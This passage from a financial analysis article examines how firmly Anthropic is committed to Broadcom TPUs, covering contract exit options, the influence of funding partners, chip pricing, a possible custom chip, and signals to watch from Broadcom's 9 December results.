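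These other deals don't necessarily take business from Broadcom. Anthropic has said that customers want more computing than it can provide and that it has underestimated its needs before. While the shortage lasts, Anthropic can use all the computing it can get, so it can add a gigawatt of GPUs without buying fewer TPUs.

### What Anthropic would cut first

Slower sales of Claude could reduce Anthropic's chip purchases. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's computing contracts bind it for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If sales slowed, Anthropic would probably cut the commitments that were cheapest to exit.

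Anthropic could start any cuts with SpaceX. Either side could end their original contract at 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), though the two companies signed more deals until October, and those may have different terms. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service. Anthropic could also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hadn't delivered, and take no more than the minimum from Amazon and Google.

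Anthropic's Broadcom leases would be harder to get out of than its GPU rentals, so it would probably return rented GPUs before it stopped taking TPUs it had already agreed to lease. That makes the 2027 forecast fairly resistant to a modest slowdown, but a severe one could leave Anthropic unable to pay for either.

The same reasoning makes the 2028 forecast weaker, because Anthropic may be able to avoid those 10 gigawatts simply by not signing a contract.

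SpaceX's right to leave its deal with Anthropic could help Broadcom. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its AI division, xAI, and might want its GPUs back. Anthropic would then need replacements quickly, and any TPUs Broadcom could spare would be an attractive option.

### Who chooses the chips?

Arya, the Bank of America analyst, asked Tan how much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's chip use "is truly their choice" and how much their cloud or funding partners dictate. He said the labs often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and sometimes on businesses connected to Nvidia. If those partners preferred other chips, Broadcom could lose business it was counting on in 2027 or 2028.

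Tan conceded the point for the short term, but repeated that both labs would run their own data centres. He told Arya that this was "actually happening."

Anthropic's prospectus supports him on this. Under the new approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that partners such as Fluidstack develop and run. It expects this to make up a growing share of its computing investment. Other companies provide the land, power and daily management, so these aren't quite Anthropic's own data centres, but it doesn't have to accept a cloud company's choice of chip.

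But a lab that controls its data centres can also fill them with products other than Broadcom's. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips. Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. The power and cooling systems may need changes to suit different racks. Tan's answer therefore addresses Arya's worry about cloud companies, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will keep choosing TPUs.

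Arya was also right that funding can influence the choice. Amazon has tied its funding to amounts of computing capacity, according to Rijo, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as it reaches certain milestones. But Broadcom now provides funding too. Anthropic can't draw the $42 billion of Broadcom notes in cash and can use them only to pay rent on equipment leased from Broadcom. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic can defer that too. In 2027, pressure from lenders will probably help Broadcom more than it hurts.

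Price is another reason for Anthropic to stay with TPUs. Leased TPU hardware costs it about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, and a powered building would bring that to about $9 billion, 44% less than the $16 billion a year per gigawatt in recent Vera Rubin deals. Interest, electricity and staff would narrow the gap, and a gigawatt of Vera Rubin may do more work than a gigawatt of TPUs. Even so, Nvidia's cloud partners would have to cut their prices a lot to win over Anthropic, which already has software for both.

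22V Research expects Broadcom chips to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade. It also expects Nvidia's share to peak in 2027, which is a little surprising. If Anthropic installs 5 gigawatts of TPUs that year, it would also have to add a lot of Nvidia hardware for Nvidia's share to rise. The forecast would make more sense if many of the TPUs came online late in the year.

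### A chip of Anthropic's own

The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Such a chip could eventually replace some of Anthropic's TPUs and make the company less dependent on Google's designs.

An AI chip of Anthropic's own design is very unlikely to affect its purchases in 2027. TMTPost estimates an 18-month lead time, so a project that began in mid-2026 would launch a chip around the end of 2027 at the earliest, and production would then take time to reach large volumes. This would also be Anthropic's first AI chip, while Google has already developed several generations.

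The chip might not reduce Anthropic's purchases from Broadcom. Samsung would manufacture it, as TSMC does for TPUs, and Anthropic could still hire Broadcom to help design it. Anthropic's purchases would then count as XPUs, as OpenAI's do. Broadcom would lose the business if Anthropic hired another design company or did most of the work itself.

### What to watch from 9 December

The most useful figure in Broadcom's results on 9 December will probably be its guidance for the following quarter. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the autumn quarter. To reach $115 billion over fiscal 2027 at a steady pace, that revenue would have to grow about 12% each quarter, to roughly $24 billion in the quarter that ends on 31 January. Slightly lower guidance wouldn't be alarming, because Tan expects more of 2027's chips to ship in the second half. The reason for any shortfall would matter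 more, because a lack of substrates would probably hold back Google too, while unfinished buildings at Anthropic's sites would threaten its rank as Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer.

| When | Event | Sign that the forecast is holding | Sign that it is slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Broadcom's results | v8i shipments to Anthropic have a start date early in 2027 | Tan moves some of the 5 gigawatts into 2028 |
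| Later in December | Broadcom's annual report | Purchase commitments for fiscal 2028 rise well above $72.9 billion | They stay flat or fall |
| Early 2027 | First deliveries under the October financing | Racks start work soon after they arrive | Racks wait for power or memory |
| Probably by the end of March 2027 | Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company | Many more leases have started | Start dates have moved back |
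| By October 2027 | Opening of the Singapore substrate plant | Output rises in time for 2028 | The plant starts late |

Rising inventory at Broadcom would be harder to interpret. The company held $4.5 billion of inventory in August and needs more to prepare for larger deliveries. But inventory would also rise if customers asked Broadcom to hold chips they couldn't install.

Anthropic's orders in the first half of 2027 should give a good indication of its purchases in 2028. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it would need to sign between about January and June 2027 for capacity that opens in mid-2028. If it announces several more gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom by then, contracts will support Tan's 10-gigawatt plan. A large new order for Trainium or Nvidia chips, with no matching order for TPUs, would suggest that Anthropic planned to use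 its buildings for those chips instead.
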